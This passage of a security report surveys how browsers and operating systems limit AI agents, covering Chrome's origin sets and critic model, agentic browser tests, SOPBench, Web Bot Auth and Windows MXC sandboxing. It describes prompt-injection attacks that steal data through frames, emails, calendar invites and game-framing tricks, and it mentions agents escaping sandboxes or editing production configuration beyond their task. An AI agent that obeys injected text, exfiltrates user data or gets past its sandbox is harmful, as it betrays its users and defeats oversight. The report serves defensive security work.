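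NIST staff have since begun a series of articles on the subject. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" here means "Super Intelligence"), summarizes the responses and still invites comments. NIST plans to use this feedback to draft a project description, the step before any demonstration that companies could copy.

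## Browsers: limiting an agent that is signed in as the user

Most websites can't give an agent its own identity with narrow permissions, as cloud services can. Few banks, for example, offer a login that can view the balance but not make payments. Websites usually recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser after login and the browser sends back with every request. A browser agent usually works where its user has already signed in, so it can do nearly everything the user can do on those sites. Limiting the agent therefore falls mainly to the browser.

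### How browsers keep websites apart

Browsers run code from many sites whose owners have no reason to trust one another. The same-origin policy stops a script on one page from reading data from a page with a different origin, meaning a different combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. If someone has a bank's site and a malicious site open in separate tabs, the malicious site's scripts cannot read the balance, change the bank's page or copy its cookies. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements.

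Site isolation adds a second barrier. Chrome runs pages from different sites in separate operating-system processes, so a page that exploits a bug in its own process should not find another site's data there.

Both protections restrict scripts but not the user, who can copy a figure from the bank's page and paste it anywhere. An agent can do the same without the user noticing when it reads one page, keeps the text in its history and types into another. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the agent itself as a cross-site channel that the policy does not cover.

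*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains how an attacker could use that channel. A malicious page displays another site's page in a frame and includes an instruction to copy everything into a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both pages and fills in the form, which automatically submits the data to the attacker. A malicious advertisement could also steal data from the page around it. This second attack is more worrying because sites with private data often prevent the first by refusing to load inside other sites' pages. In both attacks, the protection offered by the same-origin policy depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

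Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked an agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, to summarise a page that contained a frame from another site and to write the summary into a text box. The agent copied the frame's private data into the box every time. It arguably followed the instruction, since the user had asked for a summary of the whole page, but few users know which parts of a page come from other sites.

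The security company Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Browser makers can't apply the policy strictly, because an agent that never carried information between sites couldn't read a recipe on one site and order the ingredients from a grocer on another. They need a rule that permits the transfers a task requires and blocks the rest.

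### Chrome's design

Google described its approach in December 2025, a few weeks before it released auto browse, the feature that lets its Gemini model act on web pages in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out the parts:

1. A Gemini model called the planner reads the page and proposes the next action. Google has trained it on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that favour the user's instructions over text on the page.
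2. A gating function that never sees web content decides which sites the task needs. It sorts them into two Agent Origin Sets: read-only sites, and read-write sites where the agent may also click and type. Chrome withholds other sites' content from the model, including their frames on a permitted page.
3. If the planner proposes a new site, a separate check decides whether the site is relevant. Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model writes to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data.
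4. A classifier examines every page for injected instructions and can block actions based on them.
5. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action and none of the page. If it vetoes the action, the planner tries again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.
6. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before a purchase, a payment or a message.
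7. A work log in the tab lists each step, and the user can pause the agent, take over or stop it.

Some of these parts are fixed rules that an injected instruction cannot argue with. Others depend on a model's judgement and can err.

| Part | Fixed rule | Model judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Chrome enforces the sets | Which sites the task needs |
| Addresses written by the model | Only known public addresses | None |
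| Injection classifier | None | Whether a page is trying to steer the agent |
| User Alignment Critic | None | Whether an action serves the user's goal |
| Confirmations | A list of sensitive sites; the model cannot read saved passwords | Whether any other action is serious enough to ask about |

Suppose a user asks Chrome to buy the ingredients for a recipe, and a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's email and post the newest message as a reply. Email is unrelated to buying groceries, so the gating check should block the agent from opening it even if the planner follows the instruction. If the instruction is instead to post the delivery address from the user's grocery account, the agent does have access to the address. But it only needs to read the recipe site, so listing that site as read-only would stop the agent from posting the address there.

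Chrome's first version of this protection tracked only the read-write set and had no separate list of read-only sites. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini read frames from other sites when they tested Chrome in January and February 2026. Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026), an August account of Chrome's protections, again describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but does not mention a read-only set.

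Even the full design cannot stop an attack that stays within one site. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company found in its own testing. A malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. The task required both reading and writing email, so Chrome's origin sets would have allowed every step.

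Chrome would then depend on the critic or on the user's confirmation. The critic would probably detect that a resignation is not an out-of-office reply. It would have more trouble with the earlier refund request, which falsely claims a manager's approval, because it has even less information than the planner.

Chrome's origin sets come closer to per-task access than most of the cloud and pipeline controls described so far. Google builds them into the feature, so users don't have to list permitted sites themselves, and the browser enforces them outside the model. Within a permitted site, however, the agent still has the user's full login. Businesses can add data-loss prevention rules with the paid Chrome Enterprise Premium, which also applies an employee's access restrictions to the employee's agent. This keeps the agent from exceeding the employee's access, but the agent can still have more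 access than its task needs.

### Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome

Other companies have made different choices. OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, and Anthropic makes Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the same tests on these products and Chrome in early 2026.

| Test | Chrome with Gemini | ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Perplexity Comet | Claude for Chrome |
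|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees pages as the signed-in user does | Yes | Only if the user chooses logged-in mode | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a frame from another site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads another site's open tab | With permission | No | No | With permission |
| Reads a typed password shown as dots | No | Yes, in logged-in mode | No | Yes |
| Types into a page at the user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
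| Types what the page requests after the user says to follow the page | No | Yes | No | No |
| Runs its own code in a page | No | No | No | Yes |

The assistants in Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox were more restricted. They did not type into pages at all, so an injected instruction could not make them fill in a form, but they were also much less useful as agents. Edge's assistant did, however, read every open tab without asking.

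Claude for Chrome's ability to run code is the most dangerous entry in the table because a hijacked agent could use it to change or submit almost anything on a page. The researchers showed that Claude would run code inside another site's frame when they asked it to, but they did not find an injection that made it do so against the user's wishes. Anthropic blocks the agent entirely from some sensitive sites, including banks, which is stricter than Chrome's request for confirmation.

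Atlas relied more on restricting the agent and on the user's attention. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not download files, install extensions, run code in the browser or access other programs on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, which removes most of the danger to their accounts but rules out tasks that require signing in.

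OpenAI has since abandoned Atlas, scheduling it to stop working on 9 August 2026 and directing users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). The app's built-in browser keeps its cookies separate from those in the user's Chrome profile and by default asks before using each new website (OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*). A user can therefore sign in to the grocer there and stay signed out of the bank and email. This is a better boundary than Atlas had, although the new agent may download files, which Atlas did not allow. The Chrome extension has no such boundary because it works in the user's existing profile, with all its logins.

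OpenAI also has a fixed rule, similar to Chrome's, to stop an agent from leaking data in the web addresses it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company checks whether a separate web crawler, with no access to user data, has already seen the exact address. If not, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. A list of trusted sites wouldn't reliably prevent leaks, because many trusted sites can forward a visitor elsewhere. An attacker might still get around the rule by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent visit them in an order that spells out the data. The rule also doesn't cover text that the agent types into a form.

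### Disclosed weaknesses and fixes

Researchers began publishing attacks on these browsers almost as soon as they appeared. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that four injection techniques could extract a user's private information from Gmail. In October 2025, the browser company Brave hid instructions in text too faint for a person to see, and Comet extracted them from a screenshot, as PPC Land reported. After Atlas launched that month, researchers steered its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link (Fortune, 2025).

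The security company Zenity found that a malicious calendar invitation could lead the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to open files on the user's own computer and send their contents out. According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Comet warned the user only after sending the data in one version of the attack, and gave no warning in another. Zenity also reported that an attacker could use the agent to get into a password manager without exploiting any flaw in it.

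Perplexity responded with a fixed rule that stops the agent from opening local files by itself. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* reports that the company also improved its injection detection and let business administrators disable the agent on sensitive sites. The block on local files is the most dependable of these fixes because it works even when an attacker has manipulated the agent.

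OpenAI relies more on training. It built an automated attacker from a language model and rewarded it for successful injections. The attacker can try each idea on a simulated copy of the agent, study how the agent reasoned and revise the attack before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that succeed. In December 2025, it gave all Atlas users a model trained this way. The method finds attacks that unfold over dozens of steps, which simpler testing tends to miss, but it can train the agent only against known attacks.

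In June 2026, the security company LayerX found that it could persuade agents they were playing a game in which their usual safety rules did not apply. All six tools it tested leaked sensitive data, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported it. The six included Atlas and Comet (Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

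Browser extensions are another way to attack an agent. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that a malicious extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension. The user has to install the malicious extension first, so this attack is harder to arrange than planting a comment on a web page. But many people already have extensions they installed years before their browser had an agent.

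### Measured success rates

OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published SOPBench, a test that did include one. They generated imitations of ten kinds of web page that hold private data, such as banking and email, and five kinds where an attacker might post or collect text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first did a task for the user on a private page, then a harmless task on a second page, where an injected instruction told it to enter the private data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted.

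The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Product and test | Date | Size | Successful attacks | With an added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, SOPBench | June 2026 | 150 runs | 99 (66%) | Not tested |
| Perplexity Comet, SOPBench | June 2026 | 150 runs with each of three models | 92 to 100 (61–67%) | Not tested |
| BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, SOPBench | June 2026 | 100 runs for each of 50 pairs of page types | 3% to 100%, depending on the pair | 0% |

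The figures for Atlas and Comet show how often attacks got past the vendors' own defences. They may be too low for a determined attacker, because the researchers tested these two browsers only with handwritten injections. On the open-source browsers, they also used a program that kept improving the injected text, which generally worked better and in one case raised the success rate from 42% to 84%. On the other hand, the figures may be too high if the imitation pages lacked some of the protections of real sites. In a smaller test of BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages, attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time.

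The leak rate depended heavily on the type of page containing the malicious request. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit pages in 3% to 42% of runs, but it leaked data from nine of the ten kinds of private page to a Google Form in every run. Forms normally collect personal details, so a malicious request probably looks more natural there.

SOPGuard, the defence that reduced BrowserOS's rate to zero, extends the same-origin policy to the agent. It labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from, and text the model produces from that data inherits the label. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with the page's own origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user. The checks increased running time by 2% to 6% and did not significantly affect how well the agent did its work.

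The zero result depends on the user refusing every improper transfer. SOPGuard would also prompt the user before an agent copied ingredients from a recipe to a grocer, and a user who sees many such prompts may stop reading them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which people often missed or ignored security warnings. Combining SOPGuard with Chrome's origin sets might reduce the number of prompts, because the origin sets could allow the expected transfers.

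Google and OpenAI have published less than Anthropic about how their own browser agents perform in such tests. Parker writes that after each engineering change, Google measures how often its automated attacks succeed, but neither his post nor OpenAI's post about Atlas gives any rates. Both companies accept that some attacks will get through. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Google calls it an open challenge, says its classifier cannot catch everything, and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through Chrome's agent boundaries.

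Roesner and Kohlbrenner's paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' summary for the public, updated in April 2026, advises only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. For most people, it is more practical to give the agent a separate browser profile signed in only to the sites the task needs.

### What a website can tell about an agent

A website's operator might want to set its own limits on agents, for example by letting them check an order but not change a delivery address. To do this, the operator has to recognise them. If an agent works in the user's own browser, the site receives the same cookies from the same internet address as when the user is clicking. The operator can look for unusually fast or regular behaviour, but can only guess from it whether an agent is acting.

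Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to identify. Traditionally, an automated visitor sends its name in a line of text called the user-agent string, which any program can copy. A site can also check the visitor's internet address against a list from the vendor, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with a digital signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a standard location on its website and signs each request with the matching private key. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A June 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots*, requires the signature to cover the address or host name of the site the agent is visiting and to state its creation and expiry times. Someone who copies a signed request therefore cannot use it on another site or after it expires.

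The proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still an IETF draft. The August version, by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, will expire in February 2027 unless they update it. Cloudflare, Akamai and AWS, which screen traffic for many websites, can already check the signatures. AWS added this feature in November 2025 and admits verified agents by default, according to an explainer called *web-bot-auth*.

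Fewer companies appear to sign their requests. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Shopify (since May 2026) and Google (since June) as signing theirs. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* cautions that Google signs only part of its automated traffic and advises sites to keep their older checks. It is unclear what share of all agent traffic is signed.

Signing can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Cloudflare signs the requests of its own remote browser service and always gives them a score of 1, which marks them as automated. A site that blocks all bots would reject such an agent but might admit an unsigned one that passes for a person. Shopify, by contrast, encourages signing by giving signed agents higher rate limits and access to certain actions.

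A valid signature identifies the company that operates the agent, but it does not show which user sent the agent, what the task is or whether an injected instruction has taken control of it. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) says that signatures solve "identity, not intent". Signatures are also a poor fit for agents in the user's own browser. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it, so each request would probably need a signature from the browser vendor's servers.

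WebMCP, another proposed standard, may help with these local agents. It lets a website offer an agent specific tools, such as one that checks an order, so the agent doesn't have to work through buttons and forms. ChatGPT's desktop app supports it, and OpenAI says each tool works only on the page that provides it and only while that page is open. A site could reasonably assume that a request through such a tool came from an agent, and could choose not to offer a tool for changing an address. But the agent could still use the user's login to change the address on the ordinary settings page.

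## Operating systems: separate accounts and sandboxes for agents

A separate browser profile limits an agent only while it works through the browser. Many agents run as ordinary programs on the user's computer, where they can open files, start other programs and use the network. The operating system controls what these programs may do, and on a desktop it usually lets them do anything their user can.

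### Why a program inherits its user's rights

When someone logs in, the operating system starts a program under that person's account. Every program launched from it, directly or indirectly, runs under the same account. When one of them tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the account may read it, but doesn't normally check which program made the request.

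Separate user accounts protect people who share a computer from one another. They are based on the assumption that a program acts for the user who started it, which is reasonable for a word processor but not for an agent that may follow a stranger's instructions. Phones give each app its own storage, but desktop systems have mostly kept the older model because people expect their programs to share files.

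Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise a folder of experimental results. File permissions can let the agent's account read the folder, but they cannot require the agent to leave out the participants' names or to stop reading once the summary is finished. They also apply to one action at a time. Permission to read the results and permission to send email may each be harmless, but an agent with both can email the raw data to a stranger.

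Narrow permissions are still useful. If the agent can read only the results folder and write only one file, an injected instruction cannot make it open the researcher's tax records. To set such limits, the operating system has to give the agent different rights from its user's, by running it under a separate account or in a sandbox.

### Windows agent accounts

Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents in October 2025, along with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how Windows creates a standard account, without administrator rights, and runs the agent under it in an agent workspace. The workspace has its own desktop, so the agent can use one program while the user works in another. The user can watch the agent, take over from it or withdraw its access.

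Agents that integrate with Windows in this way must carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block one that turns out to be malicious. The signature does not protect against a well-made agent that follows an injected instruction. Agents that don't integrate with Windows in this way are also not covered. For example, a coding agent that someone downloads and starts in a terminal still runs under that person's account.

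The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. At first, this let agents read and write files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, where many people keep nearly all their files.

A preview version in December 2025 added a setting for each agent that lets the user always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The setting still covers all six folders together. Microsoft states as a principle on the same page that agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The researcher could get closer to this by refusing access to the six folders and sharing only the results folder with the agent's account, as she might with a colleague, but she would have to remember to stop sharing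 it.

An agent account can also open any folder that all accounts on the computer can open, and by default it can use any program installed for all users. However, the December version runs agent connectors, the MCP servers that link agents to Windows programs, inside the workspace by default.

Microsoft warns that prompt injection could lead to data theft or malware installation, and asks users to understand these risks before turning the feature on. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) described the workspace as being in private preview in November 2025. In December, it was still a preview for Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows.

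### The 2026 design

An account with its own desktop is more than an agent needs to run a short script. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, June 2026) introduced Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC), an open-source library that offers several levels of isolation. The agent's developer builds MXC into the harness and lists the files and network destinations that a piece of code may use. MXC then has the operating system enforce the list.

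The lightest level, process isolation, keeps the code in the user's own session but restricts what it can open or contact. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which have to respond quickly while a developer works. Because the agent shares the developer's session, its activity could look like the developer's. Windows can tag the agent's processes to distinguish them from the developer's, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*.

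Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, as the agent workspace does. Windows assigns that account a local identity or one issued by Entra, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and attributes everything in the session to it. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced the steps through the source code:

1. Windows creates a new user account for the agent.
2. MXC shares the requested folders with this account, which has no access to the user's own folders otherwise.
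3. Windows starts a session and runs the agent's program in it.
4. After the program finishes, MXC ends the session and Windows deletes the account.

An account that lasts for a single run comes close to a per-task identity, which none of the large cloud products provides. However, the harness sets the session's length, and MXC also supports long sessions in which one account could serve many tasks. The agent cannot read the user's profile or the secrets that Windows encrypts for that user. This should stop it from reading the logins stored in the user's browser, but an agent that legitimately needs those accounts has to sign in again.

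In the June version, when MXC shares a folder, the agent also gets everything inside it, so a request to share the whole drive would have exposed nearly the entire computer. Microsoft added what its programmers called an emergency mitigation, a filter that silently drops requests for drives and major system folders. The filter compares the text of folder names, and some alternative spellings get past it. Because the harness makes these requests, not the agent, the filter mainly protects against a developer's mistakes. Holmwood also found that the exact privileges of the agent's account depended on a part of Windows that Microsoft had not yet released.

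The table gives the latest stage that Microsoft or others have reported for each part.

| Part | Latest reported stage | What a customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | Preview for Windows Insiders, December 2025 | Turn on an experimental setting as administrator |
| MXC with process isolation | General availability, October 2026 | Use an agent whose maker has built it in |
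| MXC session isolation, without a desktop | Experimental, June 2026 | Run a preview version of Windows |
| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental, October 2026 | Use an agent that opts in to experimental features |
| Entra identities that separate local agent activity from the user's | "Soon", October 2026 | Wait |
| MXC rules set through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service | Microsoft was introducing them in November 2026 | Write the rules |
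| Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on cloud PCs | General availability by June 2026 | Subscribe to the service |

The October entries come mostly from Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) described the Intune rules on 20 November. Until a company has such rules, the agent's maker decides how strict the sandbox is.

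The announcement illustrates process isolation with a coding agent updating a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's code but only to read the production server's configuration. Without a boundary, it might edit the configuration anyway to finish faster, which could break the live site. With MXC, Windows blocks that edit regardless of the model's output. However, the developer has to identify the configuration in advance, and the agent could still break the site by pushing new code if each push automatically redeploys it.

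In June, Microsoft warned developers that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some generated policies were too permissive. Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a barrier that it promises to repair if someone breaks through. It had made that promise for the agent workspace the previous October, so MXC, the newer design, started with a weaker guarantee.

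Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the first stable release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a programmer's personal notes on the project, points out that none of the underlying sandboxes changed when the warning disappeared. It recommends treating MXC as a guard against accidents, not a determined attacker, which seems sensible until outside researchers have tested the stable version.

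### One policy on three operating systems

MXC translates a policy into controls that Windows, macOS and Linux already have, rather than adding a new sandbox. The policy is a short text file that specifies a command to run, which folders it may read, which it may change, and its access to the network, screen and clipboard. For the researcher, the harness could make the results folder readable and a single output folder writable, and block the network.

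On Windows, Holmwood found that the default method worked as follows in June:

1. MXC creates a restricted identity called an AppContainer, which starts with almost no access.
2. It gives this identity access to the permitted folders. On newer versions of Windows, the operating system can do this as part of starting the program. Otherwise, MXC adds entries to the folders' own permission lists and removes them afterwards.
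3. It sets firewall rules that apply only to this identity, so other programs keep their normal access.
4. It starts the program in a suspended state, without the harness's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.
5. It applies limits on the clipboard, the screen and simulated typing, and only then lets the program run.

The restrictions are in place before the first instruction runs, so malicious code has no chance to act before they take effect. Editing folder permissions is the clumsiest part. If MXC crashes, the extra permission entries could remain, so it keeps a record of them and removes any leftovers the next time it starts.

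| | Windows | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default method | AppContainer | Bubblewrap | Seatbelt |
| How it restricts files | An identity with almost no access of its own | A private view of the file system | A list of rules that the kernel applies to the program |
| Network rules for named sites | Listed as unsupported in June 2026 | Supported | Unsupported; a developer has to use a proxy |
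| Stronger isolation through MXC | Separate session, Linux container, micro-VM or full virtual machine | Container or micro-VM | None |

The same policy can therefore give different protection on different computers. In an online discussion summarised in the MXC notes, Simon Willison called this the universal challenge of building one layer over several technologies. macOS enforces the least of the three systems. On both macOS and Linux, MXC can now force all outbound traffic through a proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy cannot connect to anything. The developer still has to supply a proxy that checks which sites the program contacts.

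Others in that discussion criticised the code. One had almost no confidence in it, and another counted about 350,000 lines, although at least half of them may be comments and tests. Somebody claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence. The kernel does most of the enforcing, so the amount of code in MXC is less worrying than it would be if MXC did the enforcing itself. A mistake in MXC is more likely to produce a policy looser than the developer intended, which is the fault Microsoft admitted in June.

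### Copilot's local sandbox

GitHub Copilot was the first major coding agent to adopt MXC. When the public preview began in June 2026, the sandbox covered only the shell commands that Copilot started (GitHub, 2026). Other tools, such as MCP servers, ran outside it. By general availability on 7 October, GitHub had extended the sandbox to MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) "where supported", which presumably leaves some outside.

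In the failing-test example, the stranger's installation script would now run in the sandbox. The developer could withhold the Git credentials, leaving no access token there for the script to steal, and could also block internet access. But the agent needs a package registry to install anything and a token to open the pull request. The developer could allow access only to the registry and open the pull request by hand, which is safer, but then the agent no longer finishes the job alone.

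The sandbox was not on by default when it was introduced. GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes* gives a command for enabling it within a session, and during the preview GitHub disabled access for members of an organisation until an owner allowed it. Companies can now require the sandbox and set rules that their developers cannot weaken. A developer working alone has to configure the Copilot app and the command-line version separately, because GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* says they don't share settings.

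Older computers may not be able to use MXC, which needs the 2024 version of Windows 11 or later. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* lists version 25H2, released in 2025, as the minimum for Copilot.

Other agents are adopting MXC too. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw among those that already support it, and Anthropic's Claude Code among those expected to. The list doesn't show how much of each agent runs inside MXC. An agent's maker can put the whole agent in the sandbox or only the code the model writes. If only that code is sandboxed, the harness keeps the user's full rights, and an injected instruction can still misuse any tool the harness runs outside the sandbox.

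### Sandboxes built by the agents' makers

OpenAI and Anthropic sandboxed their agents without waiting for Microsoft. On macOS, the command-line version of Codex uses Seatbelt, as MXC does. Holmwood reports that on Linux it combines two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files, and any program it starts inherits the restriction. Seccomp lets a program give up the ability to make certain kinds of request to the kernel, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to exploit a kernel bug.

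Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, developed for Claude Code, also relies on Seatbelt on macOS, but it can restrict an agent to a list of permitted domains, which MXC cannot do there without a separate proxy. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, instead runs in a complete Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with seccomp and a list of permitted sites as further restrictions. This heavier design suits Cowork's users, who are less likely than programmers to notice a suspicious command and don't need the agent to use the compilers installed on their computers.

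Apple and the Linux distributions supply the parts for these sandboxes but leave agent makers to assemble them. Holmwood wrote that, before MXC, no operating-system vendor had offered its own solution for running agent code. Apple requires apps from its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox based on Seatbelt, but coding agents usually come from elsewhere. macOS also requires the user's permission before a program opens folders such as Documents, but an agent started in a terminal can use whatever access the user has given the terminal. Apple deprecated the public interface to Seatbelt years ago, so anyone who builds on it depends on an interface that Apple advises developers not to use.

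Linux distributions such as Fedora and Ubuntu include systems that confine programs by policy (SELinux and AppArmor, respectively). The standard policies mostly cover background services, so a program the user starts in a terminal normally runs without these limits. The sandboxing tool Bubblewrap is widely available because Flatpak, a popular format for desktop apps, uses it. A user could run an agent in Bubblewrap, but would have to work out every folder and tool the agent needs.

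### What each kind of isolation protects and costs

An agent that only reads a folder of results needs less protection around it than one that runs a stranger's code. The main choices are:

| Isolation | What it protects | What stays exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Files, sites and screen functions outside the policy | The shared kernel and everything the policy allows | Little delay, but someone has to write the policy |
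| Separate session | Also the user's desktop, clipboard, profile and saved secrets | The shared kernel, and files open to every account | Folders to share and accounts to sign in to again |
| Container | Files and software outside the container | The shared kernel and any folders shared with the container | A software environment to build and keep up to date |
| Micro-VM | The computer's own kernel as well as its files | Any folders shared with the virtual machine | Some memory, and many ordinary programs may not run |
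| Full virtual machine | The same, with room for a complete operating system | Any folders shared with the virtual machine | Much more memory and a slower start |
| Cloud PC | The user's whole computer | Any data and accounts that the agent can use from the cloud | A subscription, and files to copy to the cloud |

The important difference between types of isolation is whether the agent shares the computer's main kernel. Process sandboxes, sessions and ordinary containers all rely on that kernel to enforce their limits, so a serious bug in it could let the agent escape. An agent in a virtual machine has its own kernel, and to escape it would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, which is smaller and harder to attack.

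Microsoft says it is working on micro-VMs because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. It wants the stronger boundary without the usual startup delay. According to the MXC notes, one of MXC's two micro-VMs is documented as starting in about 100 milliseconds and using about 100 MB of memory. The speed depends on restoring a saved copy of the running system, which works only on Windows, so on Linux the virtual machine must boot from scratch every time. The other micro-VM offers a choice of environments, including Python and Node, which may be enough for a short script but not for a project with its own compiler and database.

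Separate sessions cause problems that are easy to overlook. In the first previews of the agent workspace, Microsoft reported that Windows would not sleep during an active Copilot conversation, and that some company computers kept profiles after the agent had finished. Both faults are minor, but leftover profiles would build up quickly on a machine that created a new account for every task.

Cloud PCs avoid most of these problems by keeping the agent off the user's computer. If an attacker takes over the agent, the company can discard the cloud PC. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* explains that Windows 365 for Agents also suits older business programs, which an agent can operate only by clicking through their windows. The agent still needs logins for those programs, and it can do as much damage with those logins from a cloud PC as from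 the user's computer.

Stronger isolation doesn't automatically restrict the network either. In June, the configuration Holmwood examined turned networking on when MXC started a full Windows virtual machine. An agent there could not have damaged the researcher's computer but could have sent her results to anyone. For her task, a process sandbox that makes the results read-only and blocks the network would probably protect the data better than a virtual machine with an open connection. For the stranger's helper package, a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead because the script may be designed to attack the kernel.

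### Whether agents need a new operating system

Some researchers think that adding sandboxes to existing systems is not enough. AgenticOS would have the operating system restrict each task to its declared network requests and the data declared for them. An ordinary operating system identifies only the account and the file it is opening.

MXC supports the opposing view that existing kernels already have most of the necessary mechanisms. It restricts access to files, the network and the screen on three operating systems without replacing their kernels. Most of what AgenticOS would have a task declare can already be enforced. Linux can limit how much traffic a program sends, and a request filter can check each request's path and method. Companies are also much more likely to install a library than to replace Windows.

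Controlling the kind of data is harder. A kernel can record that an agent opened the results folder, but it cannot detect whether a sentence in the summary reveals a participant's name. An operating system could label the agent's output with the files it has read, much as SOPGuard does with web pages. But the labels would soon cover almost everything the agent writes, because once it has read a confidential file, any later sentence might draw on that file. The system would then have to block most of the agent's output or prompt the user repeatedly.

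Neither approach specifies who turns "summarise these results" into a policy. The researcher is unlikely to write one herself, but a model could draft it from her request before the agent reads any files, much as Chrome chooses a task's permitted sites without seeing web content. An instruction injected into the results could not influence this draft, but the draft might omit a folder the agent turns out to need.

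MXC also has an audit mode that records what a program uses and writes a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, so Microsoft says never to use the mode on untrusted code. Like an allowlist built from observed traffic, a recorded policy suits a compiler better than an agent, because a compiler opens much the same files every time.

When a policy blocks something, the agent needs a way to continue. Millward reports that agents using MXC will be able to explain which permission they lack, request it where the software supports this, or choose a safe alternative. One programmer in the online discussion wanted the sandbox to start with minimal access and collect blocked requests on a dashboard, so the agent could keep working while it waited for an answer. The researcher could then approve a missing folder when she had time, instead of answering a prompt every few minutes.

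## Tracing an action to the agent, task and person behind it

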